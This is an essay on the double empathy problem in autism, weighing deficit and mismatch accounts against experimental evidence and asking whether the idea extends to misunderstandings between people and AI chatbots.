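# Double empathy as a model for misunderstanding between humans and AI systems

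## The double empathy problem and its extension to AI

The double empathy problem is the claim that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because they differ, not because autistic people lack a social ability. Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, introduced the term to the academic literature in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). The idea has since spread beyond autism research. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), a report of a keynote lecture by Milton, mentions dementia care as one field it now influences. Conversations between people and AI systems also go wrong, and Milton's idea might describe those failures too.

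Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to clean up a letter to her landlord, meaning that it should fix the spelling. The chatbot makes the whole letter smooth and formal, and turns her blunt sentence about three weeks without a boiler into a polite remark about heating concerns. She replies that she only wanted it cleaned up. The chatbot apologises warmly and writes an even more formal version.

Most obviously, the chatbot missed what the tenant meant, which a friend reading over her shoulder probably would have understood. But the tenant also misunderstood the chatbot. She took its apology as a sign that it had understood her complaint, which is what an apology from a person would usually mean. She repeated the phrase that had caused the trouble, when "change nothing but the spelling" might have ended it. She also assumed that the chatbot could draw on things she had never typed, such as how angry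 she was and how well the landlord knew her. The exchange can therefore be described as the machine's failure, or as two sides each working from a poor model of the other. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but only the second gives the tenant something to learn instead of leaving all the work to the engineers.

### Autism as impaired theory of mind

Psychologists faced the same choice in describing autism, and for decades most chose the first description. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, proposed that autistic children lack this ability, and that this could explain a crucial part of their social difficulty. They tested the proposal with a puppet play. In the usual version, a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and a second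 puppet, Anne, moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look. A child who names the box fails the test, having answered from their own knowledge instead of Sally's belief. The study compared autistic children, who tended to fail, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome.

The idea grew into what *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* describes as the dominant account of autism since the mid-1980s, in which a single impairment has to explain everything associated with the diagnosis. Later statements of the theory were more graded. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* describes impairment "to varying degrees" and lists harder tests for older children and adults, such as spotting a faux pas or naming a mental state from a photograph of the eyes. All of these are deficit accounts, which trace misunderstanding to a missing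 or weak ability on one side.

The evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind has not held up well. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, point out that many other children fail the puppet test, including deaf children, blind children and children with Down's syndrome, who were a comparison group in the 1985 study. Vocabulary predicts a child's result better than an autism diagnosis does. A picture-ordering study by Baron-Cohen and colleagues found a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between autistic and typically developing children, but when four other teams repeated it, their pooled gap was 0.04 standard deviations. Two of the best-known tests barely correlate with each other (about 0.09 on average, across 27 samples), which is odd if both measure the same ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau openly oppose the theory, and their case is strongest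 against its boldest form, that all autistic people and only autistic people lack a theory of mind. It is weaker against the modest claim that autistic people score lower on average on some of these tasks.

### Milton's proposal

Milton's objection applies even to well-designed tests, because testing one person in a conversation cannot show that the other understands any better. He defined the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which grows as their perceptions of the everyday world diverge. He took his vocabulary from sociology, where the "natural attitude" is the unreflective assumption that the world is as one sees it and that other people see it the same way. That assumption breaks down when an autistic and a non-autistic person talk, which is unusual for the non-autistic person but an everyday and often traumatic experience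 for the autistic person.

Milton's definition rests on the claim that the people in a social situation create its subtext as they interact. Psychologists tend to treat that subtext as something already there, which a competent person can read. If Milton is right, there is no neutral standard for judging that only one party has misunderstood. He adds that non-autistic people's guesses about autistic people's mental states are "often wildly inaccurate", and that autistic people often find the attempt intrusive.

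Milton argues that one side gets the blame because someone who regards their own way of interacting as normal and correct can label the other person as the one with the problem. The label removes any need to question their own perceptions, so it resolves the misunderstanding for them but not for the other person. Milton, Gurbuz and López (2022), in *The ‘double empathy problem’*, say more plainly that the problem has traditionally been placed in the autistic person's brain, and they insist that power is unequal in these encounters. The problem is therefore mutual but not equal. Milton suggests that many autistic people have learned more about non-autistic society than the reverse, because they need that knowledge to get by, while non-autistic people can mostly manage without knowing anything about autistic minds.

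*The social self* (Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording, 2026) proposes a concrete mechanism for the mismatch, called "double invisibility". Non-autistic people produce and expect a steady stream of glances, gestures and facial expressions without being aware of it. Autistic people produce and expect far less of this, or none, and are equally unaware of it. If this is correct, neither partner can easily tell the other what has gone wrong. A mismatch account like this one attributes misunderstanding to the difference between two sides, each better understood by its own members.

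The core of the definition is not restricted to autism. The 2012 paper already notes that a lack of insight is very common in many kinds of social interaction, and Milton and colleagues write that the breakdown "can happen between any two people", though it is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. *The double empathy problem* (Milton, 2018) compares it to talking with someone who has a different first language or no interest in the topic.

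This breadth makes it possible to consider extending the idea to AI, but an idea this broad may explain little about any particular person. According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, the first major critique, published in 2024, argued that the concept is poorly defined and has too little data behind it; Milton replied that it came from sociological theory, not psychological science, and agreed that it needs refining. The Transmitter's *Double empathy, explained* also notes that much of the evidence consists of anecdotal reports and small studies, although psychologists have run experiments comparing autistic, non-autistic and mixed pairs. It also reports Baron-Cohen's view that the idea is not necessarily incompatible with the older theories, since it mainly draws attention to both sides of an interaction.

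### Two kinds of empathy

The word "empathy" covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out another person's state of mind. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test* uses the term interchangeably with "theory of mind". Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling or being moved by it. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. A skilled con artist, for example, reads people well but cares little about what happens to them.

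*Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* reports that studies have consistently found lower cognitive empathy in autistic people, but conflicting results for affective empathy, with some finding deficits and others finding levels equal to or above those of comparison groups. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic people rated themselves lower than non-autistic people did on both kinds, by about one standard deviation for cognitive empathy, one for affective empathy with positive emotions, and half of one for affective empathy with negative emotions. Their ratings of affective empathy also varied much more than those of non-autistic people. These findings don't settle the dispute between deficit and mismatch, because either could lower the scores. People who rate their own ability to read others are presumably thinking of the people they actually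 meet, who for most autistic people are mostly non-autistic.

The contrast is sharper still for AI systems. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models several standard psychological tests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than the human participants on a test about misunderstandings, white lies and double bluffs, but the models scored well below people on a questionnaire about affective empathy. These models date from 2024, so the exact scores are out of date. The questionnaire result was not strong evidence anyway, because it records how a model describes itself, which may have little to do with what happens inside it. Whether AI systems have feelings to share is a separate dispute. The tenant's trouble with her letter was cognitive on both sides, and the comparison with double empathy has to explain that kind of failure.

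### What a language model is

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, and train it on an enormous amount of mostly human writing. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and the training procedure adjusts these values to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. After enough training, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then have people, and increasingly other models, rate its answers, and train it further to produce answers that rate well. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the answers.

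Such a model therefore learns about people largely from what they have written and from which replies earned approval. Raters like a warm apology after a complaint, whether or not the next draft is any better. Brogan, in *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, reports that chatbots built on these models can give people a compelling sense of speaking with a fellow human.

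### The term in AI research

AI research uses the term "double empathy" mostly in work on misunderstanding between people. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built on language models, for practising communication with autistic partners. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) examines the beliefs of researchers, designers and engineers who make human-like AI, and asks whether their notion of "human" leaves out autistic ways of communicating. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) finds that at least some language models treat a breakdown between autistic and non-autistic speakers as one-sided, contrary to Milton's idea, and warns that this could harm autistic users. In all three, the misunderstanding is between humans, and the AI system is a go-between, an imitation of a human or a biased observer.

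Direct applications of the double empathy problem to humans and AI systems are very hard to find. The clearest is a short, informal post on the Aphantasia Network website, Camden's *Neurodivergence and AI*. Camden suggests that neurodivergent people (those whose minds work differently from the majority's, including autistic people) and AI both tend to process information from the bottom up, which makes communication between them easier. He feels that this is "related to the double empathy problem" and that neurodivergent people may have an advantage. He offers no evidence and frames the post as a question to other readers. His claim is also narrower than it may look, because it groups AI systems with neurodivergent people and puts everyone else on the other side of the divide.

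The blog post *ai and neurodiversity* (2024) recommends embracing AI as a distinct "other" instead of making it mimic human intelligence. It warns that forcing AI to resemble a typical human mind invites problems already familiar in human societies. The post offers advice about how to regard AI, but does not claim that misunderstandings between people and AI systems are mutual.

Comparisons between autistic people and machines have an unpleasant history. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote the claim that only autistic people, "together with robots and chimpanzees", lack a theory of mind. Extending Milton's idea to AI means comparing two relationships and claiming that what goes wrong between autistic and non-autistic people also goes wrong between humans and AI systems. This does not require any likeness between autistic people and machines, whether Camden's or the older one.

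### The argument

Nobody seems to have written out the case for the extension in full. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. Misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs in both directions.
2. Its cause is the dissimilarity between the two sides, not a missing or weak ability on one of them.
3. Humans and AI systems are dissimilar in the respects that matter for understanding.
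4. Misunderstanding between humans and AI systems also runs in both directions.

Milton and his colleagues supply the two premises about autism. The two about AI are additions to their work. From the four together, a defender of the extension would draw two conclusions:

- Failures of understanding between humans and AI systems are mismatches, not defects of one side.
- Both sides should share the work of repair.

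The conclusion about mismatches rests on an analogy, so true premises would make it more likely but would not prove it. Misunderstanding in both directions is not enough to show a mismatch, because two parties who are both bad at understanding others will also misunderstand each other. An AI system could easily be both unlike a human and bad at a task. If next year's chatbot is no more human than this year's but asks the tenant whether she wants the spelling fixed or the whole letter rewritten, then much of the original failure came from weak ability.

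The word "double" is also hard to apply to AI. Milton calls the problem double because both people experience it, but the four premises do not require an AI system to experience anything, and whether any AI system does is an open question. The extension to AI keeps only the weaker idea that each side has wrong expectations of the other and acts on them. It leaves out distress, at least on the machine's side, and distress is a large part of why double empathy matters in autism.

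That loss matters most for the conclusion about repair, which does not follow from the claim about mismatches without a further moral premise. Describing two parties as mismatched does not settle which of them ought to change. For autism, the missing premise is easy to supply. Milton and colleagues note that constant misunderstanding damages autistic people's mental health, and if autistic people have also done most of the adapting, the majority should in fairness take on some of it. The argument from fairness is much weaker for a chatbot. Unless the chatbot has interests of its own, it suffers no injustice by doing all the adapting, and the company that sells it can retrain it. Someone could accept that every such failure is a mismatch and still hold that the company owes the whole repair. Someone could also reject the mismatch account and still advise the tenant to ask for the spelling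 and nothing else, because that takes her only five words.

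## Deficit or mismatch: the test and the autism experiments

Both accounts of autism predict that conversations between autistic and non-autistic people will often go wrong, so those conversations alone cannot show which account is right. The accounts make different predictions about conversations between autistic people. If autistic people lack a social ability, two autistic people should understand each other worst of all, since both lack it. If the misunderstanding comes from differences between the two groups, two autistic people should understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do.

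A proper test therefore needs two kinds of reader (the person trying to understand) and two kinds of target (the person they are trying to understand). Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023), in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, set out what each account predicts for the four combinations. A deficit account predicts that non-autistic people are the better readers, whoever they are reading. Milton's account predicts that each group reads its own members better. Sheppard and colleagues treat this as a key prediction for non-autistic readers, but say only that it "arguably" follows for autistic ones. Their caution is reasonable, because Milton's definition concerns encounters between unlike people and implies nothing about how well two autistic people will get on. The mismatch account does make a prediction about this, which experiments can test.

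### The four-cell test

Suppose that a reader's score for understanding a target is the sum of four things:

- a baseline, which depends on how hard the task is
- the reader's skill
- the target's legibility, or how easily other people can read them
- a bonus if reader and target are of the same kind

A deficit account attributes the misunderstanding to autistic people's low skill at reading others, while a mismatch account attributes it to the advantage people have in reading others like themselves. Neither account covers legibility in much detail. Some people may be hard for everyone to read, including people like themselves.

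To isolate the bonus, add the two matched scores and subtract the two mixed ones. Each group does the reading once in a matched pair and once in a mixed pair, and each group is also the target once in each. Baseline, skill and legibility therefore all cancel, leaving only the bonus, counted twice. Here are two invented sets of results:

| | Non-autistic reads non-autistic | Autistic reads autistic | Non-autistic reads autistic | Autistic reads non-autistic | Matched minus mixed |
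|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mismatch | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| No mismatch | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

With pure mismatch, everyone gains 20 points from having a partner of their own kind. With no mismatch, autistic people lose 20 points as readers and another 20 as targets, so they do worst with each other. The mixed scores are identical in both rows, so anyone who measured only mixed pairs would see failure in both directions but could not tell whether the cause was a mismatch or one group being both worse at reading others and harder to read.

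Testing only non-autistic readers does not help either, because such a study compares the 80 in the first column with the 60 in the third, and those numbers are also the same in both rows. Several studies cited in support of double empathy have this design.

A sum above zero is good but not conclusive evidence of a bonus, because the model assumes that weaknesses add up, and they might multiply instead. If autistic people kept three quarters of the score as readers and three quarters as targets, they would score 45 with each other, not the 40 that adding predicts, and the sum would be 5 without any bonus. Small positive sums are therefore ambiguous. Even a clear bonus wouldn't rule out a deficit, since a group could have lower skill and still do better with its own members than with outsiders. It also wouldn't show where the bonus comes from, which might be shared experience, similar ways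 of moving or greater effort with people like oneself.

### Stories passed along a chain

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential experiment on double empathy that used a version of the game Telephone. Seventy-two adults formed nine chains of eight people. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story about a bear on a surreal adventure, which contained 30 scorable details. That person retold it to the next, and so on down the chain. Each person's score was the number of details they passed on.

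People in the autistic chains passed on an average of 12.96 details and people in the non-autistic chains 12.40, a negligible difference. In the mixed chains the average was 8.92. If we use that average for both mixed cells, the two matched cells together exceed the two mixed cells by about 7.5 details, so matching adds nearly four details per cell in a story of 30. This is close to the pure mismatch pattern, and it seems to count strongly against the idea that autistic people are poor communicators whoever they are talking to.

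Crompton and colleagues describe the mixed chains as losing information faster, but the coefficients in their main regression imply the opposite. By those coefficients, the mixed chains were about five and a half details behind the non-autistic ones at the first person and only one and a half behind at the eighth. Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, who had heard the story from the researcher, so much of the gap existed before any autistic person had retold the story.

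Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in, and Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first speakers may have been anxious about talking to an autistic person, or may have simplified the story because they thought it would help the listener. Either would be a real disadvantage of mixing, but it would come from beliefs about autism rather than a failure to understand each other. The researchers also rescored everyone as a percentage of what the first person in their chain had passed on. Mixed chains still scored lowest, at about 52 per cent, compared with 59 for non-autistic chains and 64 for autistic ones, so the first speakers don't explain everything. But one poor retelling lowers every later score in the chain, because people can't pass on details they never heard. With only three mixed chains, the study provides much less independent evidence than 72 participants would suggest.

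Several of the same researchers then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) reported results from 311 people in chains of six, at Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. This was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data. Each chain passed on both a new fictional story and a factual text, and the analysis accounted for scores within a chain depending on each other.

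This time the type of chain made no significant difference. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The data from the fictional story were 7.91 times more likely under a model that ignored chain type than under one that included it, and the data from the factual text were 125 times more likely. This is positive evidence that chain type didn't matter, rather than just a failure to find an effect.

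In one result, the autistic chains did worse than the non-autistic chains, losing roughly three more details of the fictional story between the first person and the sixth. The researchers had not predicted this, it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and they report nothing similar for the factual text. The result is too weak to justify returning to the deficit account, but a further replication should look for it.

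The replication fits neither account well. A general communication deficit should have made the autistic chains clearly worst, and a mismatch should have made the mixed chains worst. Crompton and colleagues think the original effect may have disappeared because their new sample was more varied, since differences in age, gender and ethnicity also affect how people get on and could have hidden the effect of neurotype. If ordinary variety among participants can hide that effect, it is probably not large. Crompton and colleagues also point out that the participants were younger than in 2020, so the autistic ones may have worked harder to pass as non-autistic, and that retelling a story is more one-sided than a real conversation.

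In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) used a task that depends less on language. The first person in each chain watched a video of someone twisting a puzzle toy of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog, practised for a minute, and then showed the next person how to do it. Among 310 adults in chains of six, the autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains again performed alike. Wilks and colleagues suggest that a mismatch may matter less when the information is mainly visual. But this experiment and the story experiment seem to have used largely the same participants. The sites and dates match, the numbers of people are almost identical, and the autistic groups have the same average age to two decimal places. The result should therefore not count as a second independent failure to replicate.

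### Reading feelings and intentions

Retelling a story about a bear may not require much insight into the listener. Sheppard and colleagues note that the 2020 chains did not directly measure mindreading. Experiments that ask people to judge someone's feelings or intentions come closer to what Milton had in mind.

Sheppard, Pillai and Wong (2016), in *How Easy is it to Read the Minds of People with Autism*, showed non-autistic viewers short silent videos of people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke or receiving compliments. Viewers were worse at identifying the event when the person was autistic, although they rated the autistic people as equally expressive for three of the four events. The autistic people's reactions were different, and non-autistic viewers had trouble interpreting them.

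A more recent study, *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), asked 81 people from the general population to watch someone describe an emotional memory of a real event and rate, moment by moment, how strongly the speaker was feeling. For happy memories, the average correlation between viewers' ratings and the speaker's own was 0.87 with non-autistic speakers and 0.78 with autistic ones. For sad memories, it was 0.91 and 0.86. There was no significant difference for anger, fear or neutral memories. Viewers still tracked autistic speakers' feelings quite well, so "mind-blindness" would be far too strong a word for their errors.

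Both studies support the neglected half of Milton's claim, that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Neither included a group of autistic viewers, so the results could reflect autistic people being hard for anyone to read as easily as a mismatch between the two groups. Cheang and colleagues did compare viewers with more and fewer autistic traits, and those with more did no better with the autistic speakers. That counts slightly against the idea that people read their own kind better, although having many autistic traits is not the same as being autistic. Their study also used only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers. If one of the autistic speakers was reserved, that alone could account for much of the difference.

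In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) tested all four pairings of autistic and non-autistic performers and viewers. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising by moving two cardboard triangles around a table with magnets. The autistic participants moved the triangles more jerkily. Several months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults watched the animations and rated how strongly each one depicted each of the four behaviours. Their accuracy score was the rating for the correct behaviour minus the average rating for the other three.

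Non-autistic viewers scored about 2.9 points higher on animations by non-autistic people than on animations by autistic people. Autistic viewers also scored higher on the non-autistic animations, but only by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. The scores for the two matched pairings therefore add up to about 2.4 points more than the scores for the two mixed pairings. Average scores were between five and seven. The interaction between the viewer's group and the animator's group was barely significant (p = 0.048).

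Sheppard and colleagues read this as a failure to find an own-kind advantage in autistic people, and they report that Brewer and colleagues also found none in another 2016 study with both kinds of reader and target. That describes the raw scores correctly, but autistic viewers could have had an advantage that did not show. Suppose the autistic animations were about 1.7 points harder for everyone to read, and both groups gained about 1.2 points from watching their own kind. The two effects would nearly cancel for autistic viewers and add together for non-autistic ones, producing the pattern Edey and colleagues observed. The same scores would also appear if only non-autistic viewers had an advantage. We can calculate the two groups' combined advantage from the scores, but not how much of it belongs to each group.

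Two preprints report different results. In one, *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (2026), 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people each watched videos of one autistic and one non-autistic storyteller, from a set of ten, and rated the storytellers' emotions as the videos played. Neither the rater's neurotype nor the storyteller's made a significant overall difference to accuracy. Autistic raters may have done relatively better with autistic storytellers, as a mismatch would predict, but the effect was very small (0.13 of a standard deviation) and fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Non-autistic raters rated their own empathy much higher than autistic raters rated theirs. Since the two groups were about equally accurate, autistic people may be underestimating themselves, which is a further reason to distrust questionnaires on this subject.

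*Rethinking the double empathy problem* is less favourable to Milton. Its participants had to learn which foods and activities someone else preferred. Non-autistic adults and autistic adolescents both drew on detailed knowledge of their own group, but both were less accurate when learning about autistic adolescents. The preprint concludes that this contradicts double empathy, at least for this kind of learning. Low legibility would produce this result. A plausible reason is that the autistic participants' preferences varied more from person to person, so knowing what autistic people generally like is not much help in guessing what one of them likes. But if both groups do worse with autistic targets and non-autistic readers do worse by a wider margin, there is still a bonus for reading someone from one's own group, so the conclusion depends on the size of each gap as well as its direction.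 The comparison also mixes neurotype with age, since the non-autistic learners were adults and the autistic ones adolescents.

### Comfort and first impressions

Rapport, or how comfortable and connected partners feel, may follow a different pattern from understanding. In the 2020 experiment, rapport was lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones. There was moderate evidence that it was also lower in mixed chains than in autistic ones when people rated the person who had told them the story, but no evidence of this when they rated the person they had told it to.

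In the replication, rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains. On a scale of 500, storytellers in those chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than tellers in mixed chains and 33 points higher than tellers in autistic chains. For listeners the gaps were about 22 and 21 points, though the second was not quite significant. Autistic and mixed chains hardly differed, so the predicted advantage for both kinds of matched pair did not appear. Matching may still have given a small bonus, because without one, mixed chains should have scored halfway between autistic and non-autistic chains, and they scored about the same as the autistic ones. The estimated bonus is about 19 points for tellers and 12 for listeners, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

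Crompton and colleagues also varied whether people knew the diagnoses in their chain. Those who knew reported slightly better rapport, by about 20 points for listeners and 18 for tellers, though the difference for tellers was not quite statistically significant. Knowing made no clear difference to how much information people passed on. So telling people what kind of partner they have may make an encounter more pleasant without making communication more accurate.

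The difference between same and mixed neurotype interactions may show up more in groups than in chains. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, put 143 adults into groups of four and gave them five minutes to build a tower. The all-autistic groups described their interactions as friendlier and more enjoyable than the mixed groups did. Autistic people reported lower rapport when non-autistic people were present, whereas non-autistic people reported similar rapport either way. So the autistic participants preferred their own neurotype here, whereas the non-autistic viewers did in the triangle experiment. Perhaps being comfortable with someone and being able to read them depend on different things. A non-autistic person might enjoy a conversation without noticing how much of it they have misunderstood.

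Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, showed 102 non-autistic students videos of five-minute conversations between strangers, without telling them who was autistic. The students rated the mixed conversations least smooth, at 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with 4.72 for autistic pairs and 5.13 for non-autistic pairs. Only the gap between mixed and non-autistic pairs was significant. If the students had disliked only autistic manners, they should have rated the autistic pairs lowest. The lower rating for mixed pairs mildly supports a mismatch in rapport, but the difference between 4.60 and 4.72 is tiny.

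Jones and colleagues describe a line of research, including a 2017 study by Sasson and colleagues, in which non-autistic people quickly formed worse impressions of autistic people and were less willing to interact with them. The effect disappeared when the non-autistic people read only a transcript of what the person had said, so the worse impressions came from how autistic people came across rather than from the content of their speech. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025), a meta-analysis, examines how far such judgments depend on the way observers encounter the person. The transcript result matters for the comparison with AI because people often encounter chatbots as text, which lacks the cues that led to the worse impressions. First impressions are also evidence of prejudice, or at least distaste, but not necessarily of misunderstanding, since people can dislike someone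 they understand perfectly.

Timing in conversation may also be part of what goes wrong, but the findings conflict. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* reports that autistic pairs more often switched speakers without any gap, and that mixed pairs left longer gaps. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* reports that autistic pairs paused for longer. It also warns against treating a difference in behaviour as a difficulty in communication. A long pause in any pair doesn't show that anyone has misunderstood, and two autistic people may both be comfortable with it.

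The clearest support for the mismatch pattern comes from how people rate their own ability. In the 2023 survey by Sheppard and colleagues, 348 people rated how well they could read autistic and non-autistic minds. Both groups thought they were better at reading their own group, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation for non-autistic people and 0.5 for autistic people. Autistic respondents also claimed to read autistic people at least as well as non-autistic respondents did. None of the accuracy experiments described here produced such a clear result. Laboratory tasks may be too artificial to detect an advantage that people experience every day, or people may mistake feeling at ease with someone for understanding them. The researchers caution that such beliefs need not match real ability.

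### The dispute over the evidence

These results are mixed, and Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue in *The Double Empathy Problem: A Derivation Chain Analysis and Cautionary Note* that the idea cannot yet be tested properly. A derivation chain is the series of steps from a concept to a measurement, and then to a prediction that data could contradict. They think the chain for double empathy is weak from the start, because researchers confuse the concept with many other things, and the confusion affects every later step. They advise against using the idea in clinical practice and other applied work until researchers have repaired the chain.

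The experiments above lend this complaint some support. Researchers have tested double empathy using details of a story, the position of plastic wedges, judgments about triangles, food preferences, friendliness and the length of pauses. Since these measures don't agree, someone can nearly always find one that supports the theory and another that doesn't. The four-cell test helps with only part of this problem, because it specifies the pattern a mismatch should produce but doesn't specify which measure should show it.

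Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the critics apply a double standard. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the deficit account starts from a concept that is no clearer. In their view, its measurements are no better. For example, if a test counts eye contact as a sign of engagement, an autistic person who cares a great deal but looks away will score badly. The low score is then interpreted as a lack of empathy, although it partly reflects how autistic the person is.

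Bollen and van Grunsven also reject the assumption that only quantitative evidence counts. Many autistic people have said that they understand each other more easily, and Bollen and van Grunsven treat this testimony as evidence and argue that the deficit account cannot explain it away. Some studies show autistic people struggling to understand each other, but the two argue that this doesn't necessarily contradict double empathy, because autistic people grow up among non-autistic people, learn to hide their own habits, and get fewer chances to practise with unusual ways of communicating. They add that even if both accounts are equally poorly supported, ethics favours double empathy, since calling autistic people deficient in empathy has helped to dehumanise them.

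The charge of a double standard seems right. Nobody should treat the deficit account as the default until there is better evidence for mismatch. But evidence against the deficit account doesn't establish mismatch, because both could be wrong, as the large replication suggests. The argument about upbringing is plausible but makes the theory hard to refute. If researchers count success between autistic people as support for double empathy and attribute failure to masking, no result from autistic pairs could count against the theory. To avoid this, they would have to measure masking, which Crompton and colleagues recommend for future work, and show that autistic people who mask less understand each other better.

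An autistic woman who says she can relax among autistic friends is the best authority on whether she is relaxed, but her testimony is weaker evidence that she has correctly guessed what her friends are thinking, as a non-autistic person's would be. The ethical argument is strongest as advice to clinicians, who have to decide how to treat people before the evidence is complete. It can't establish what causes the misunderstanding, and the extension to AI depends on that cause.

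### How far the first two premises stand

The premise that misunderstanding runs in both directions is reasonably well supported. Non-autistic people misread autistic people in several experiments with quite different materials, and Bollen and van Grunsven note that even their opponents accept this half of the claim. The effects are mostly modest, and the 2026 preprint found no overall difference between autistic and non-autistic storytellers, so it is safer to say that this misreading happens often than that it always happens. These newer experiments give little support to the older half of the claim, that autistic people misread non-autistic people. Neither Edey and colleagues nor the preprint found a significant difference in overall accuracy between autistic and non-autistic participants.

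The premise that dissimilarity is the cause is much less certain. It depends on a same-kind bonus, and the two experiments that come closest to showing one in mind-reading have p-values of 0.048 and 0.059. The large replication found no bonus in passing on information, and low legibility remains a serious rival explanation. The evidence for a bonus is somewhat better for comfort than for accuracy, but people can feel at ease without understanding each other. Most of these results would fit a small bonus that appears only in some kinds of encounter, or no bonus at all if the 2020 chains and the triangle experiment were partly luck.

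Those who extend double empathy to AI therefore can't cite autism research as a settled case of mismatch. Evidence that differences between humans and AI systems cause their misunderstandings will have to come from studies of humans and AI systems, including human-human and AI-AI pairs.

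## Humans and AI systems as differently built minds

Experiments can show that dissimilar people misread each other without showing why they do. The reason matters when extending the double empathy model to AI, because a cause specific to humans, such as dislike of an unfamiliar way of moving, would not apply to a chatbot.

### Simulation and mind-space

One simple explanation is that people use their own minds as models of everyone else's. According to simulation theory, a person who wants to know how someone feels imagines being in the same situation and assumes the other person feels what they would feel. This works well when the two would respond alike, but otherwise the guess leans towards the person's own reactions. For example, someone who goes silent at parties only when angry will assume that a quiet guest is angry.

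Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019), in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, suggest instead that people place other minds in a "mind-space", whose dimensions are the ways in which minds vary, such as suspiciousness, forgetfulness or intelligence. The dimensions can be correlated, so learning that someone is suspicious may change one's estimate of how aggressive they are. To infer what someone is thinking, people first locate that person in the space, then judge how probable each mental state is, given the location and the situation.

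Their example is the puppet test. If Sally is very suspicious and expects Anne to steal from her, she may well look first in Anne's box, an answer the standard test marks as wrong. The reader's picture of the person matters less when the situation is extreme. Almost anyone chased by a bear would be frightened, but the interpretation of an ambiguous remark depends much more on the reader's view of the speaker.

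The two theories give different reasons why similarity helps. In simulation, it helps directly because a person's own mind is a good model of a similar mind. In mind-space, it helps because people build the space from the minds they have met, and they have usually met more minds of their own kind. The theories therefore make different predictions for a minority. An autistic person who has spent a lifetime among non-autistic people should read them fairly well according to mind-space, but should keep misreading them if people can only simulate. The triangle experiment and the 2026 preprint, which found autistic readers about as accurate overall as non-autistic ones, fit mind-space better. If mind-space is right, people can learn to read a language model with practice, however unlike them it is, whereas practice won't help much if they can only simulate.

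Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, tested the theory with recordings of mock job interviews. Fifty-five adults estimated the personality and intelligence of each interviewer and candidate, then guessed their thoughts, such as how well the candidate believed the interview had gone. The people in the recordings had taken personality and intelligence tests and had privately reported their thoughts at the time, so the researchers knew the right answers. Most theory of mind tests have no such answers because their characters are fictional and have no real thoughts.

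Participants who judged the traits more accurately also judged the thoughts more accurately. That alone could mean that some people try harder at both, but the researchers also found that participants used their estimates of traits to infer the thoughts. The recordings included only eight people and no AI systems, so the study supports the mechanism without showing how widely it applies.

### From an error about the speaker to an error about the message

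Suppose Maya shows Tom a calculation and he replies, "That is wrong." From a conventionally polite speaker, who would normally soften a correction, this reply signals hostility with probability 0.7. From a direct speaker, the probability is only 0.1. If Maya thinks there is a probability *p* that Tom is the polite kind, her estimate that he is being hostile should be:

0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*

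If Tom is direct and Maya knows it, *p* is 0 and her estimate is 0.1. If she is instead 90 per cent sure that he is conventionally polite, *p* is 0.9 and her estimate is 0.64. She knows what the words mean from each kind of speaker and has done the sum correctly, so the whole error of 0.54 comes from misjudging which kind of speaker Tom is. Her error about the message is 0.6 times her error about the speaker, because the correct estimates for the two kinds of speaker differ by 0.6. If a remark meant the same thing from both, that difference would be zero and misjudging the speaker would cause no error about the message.

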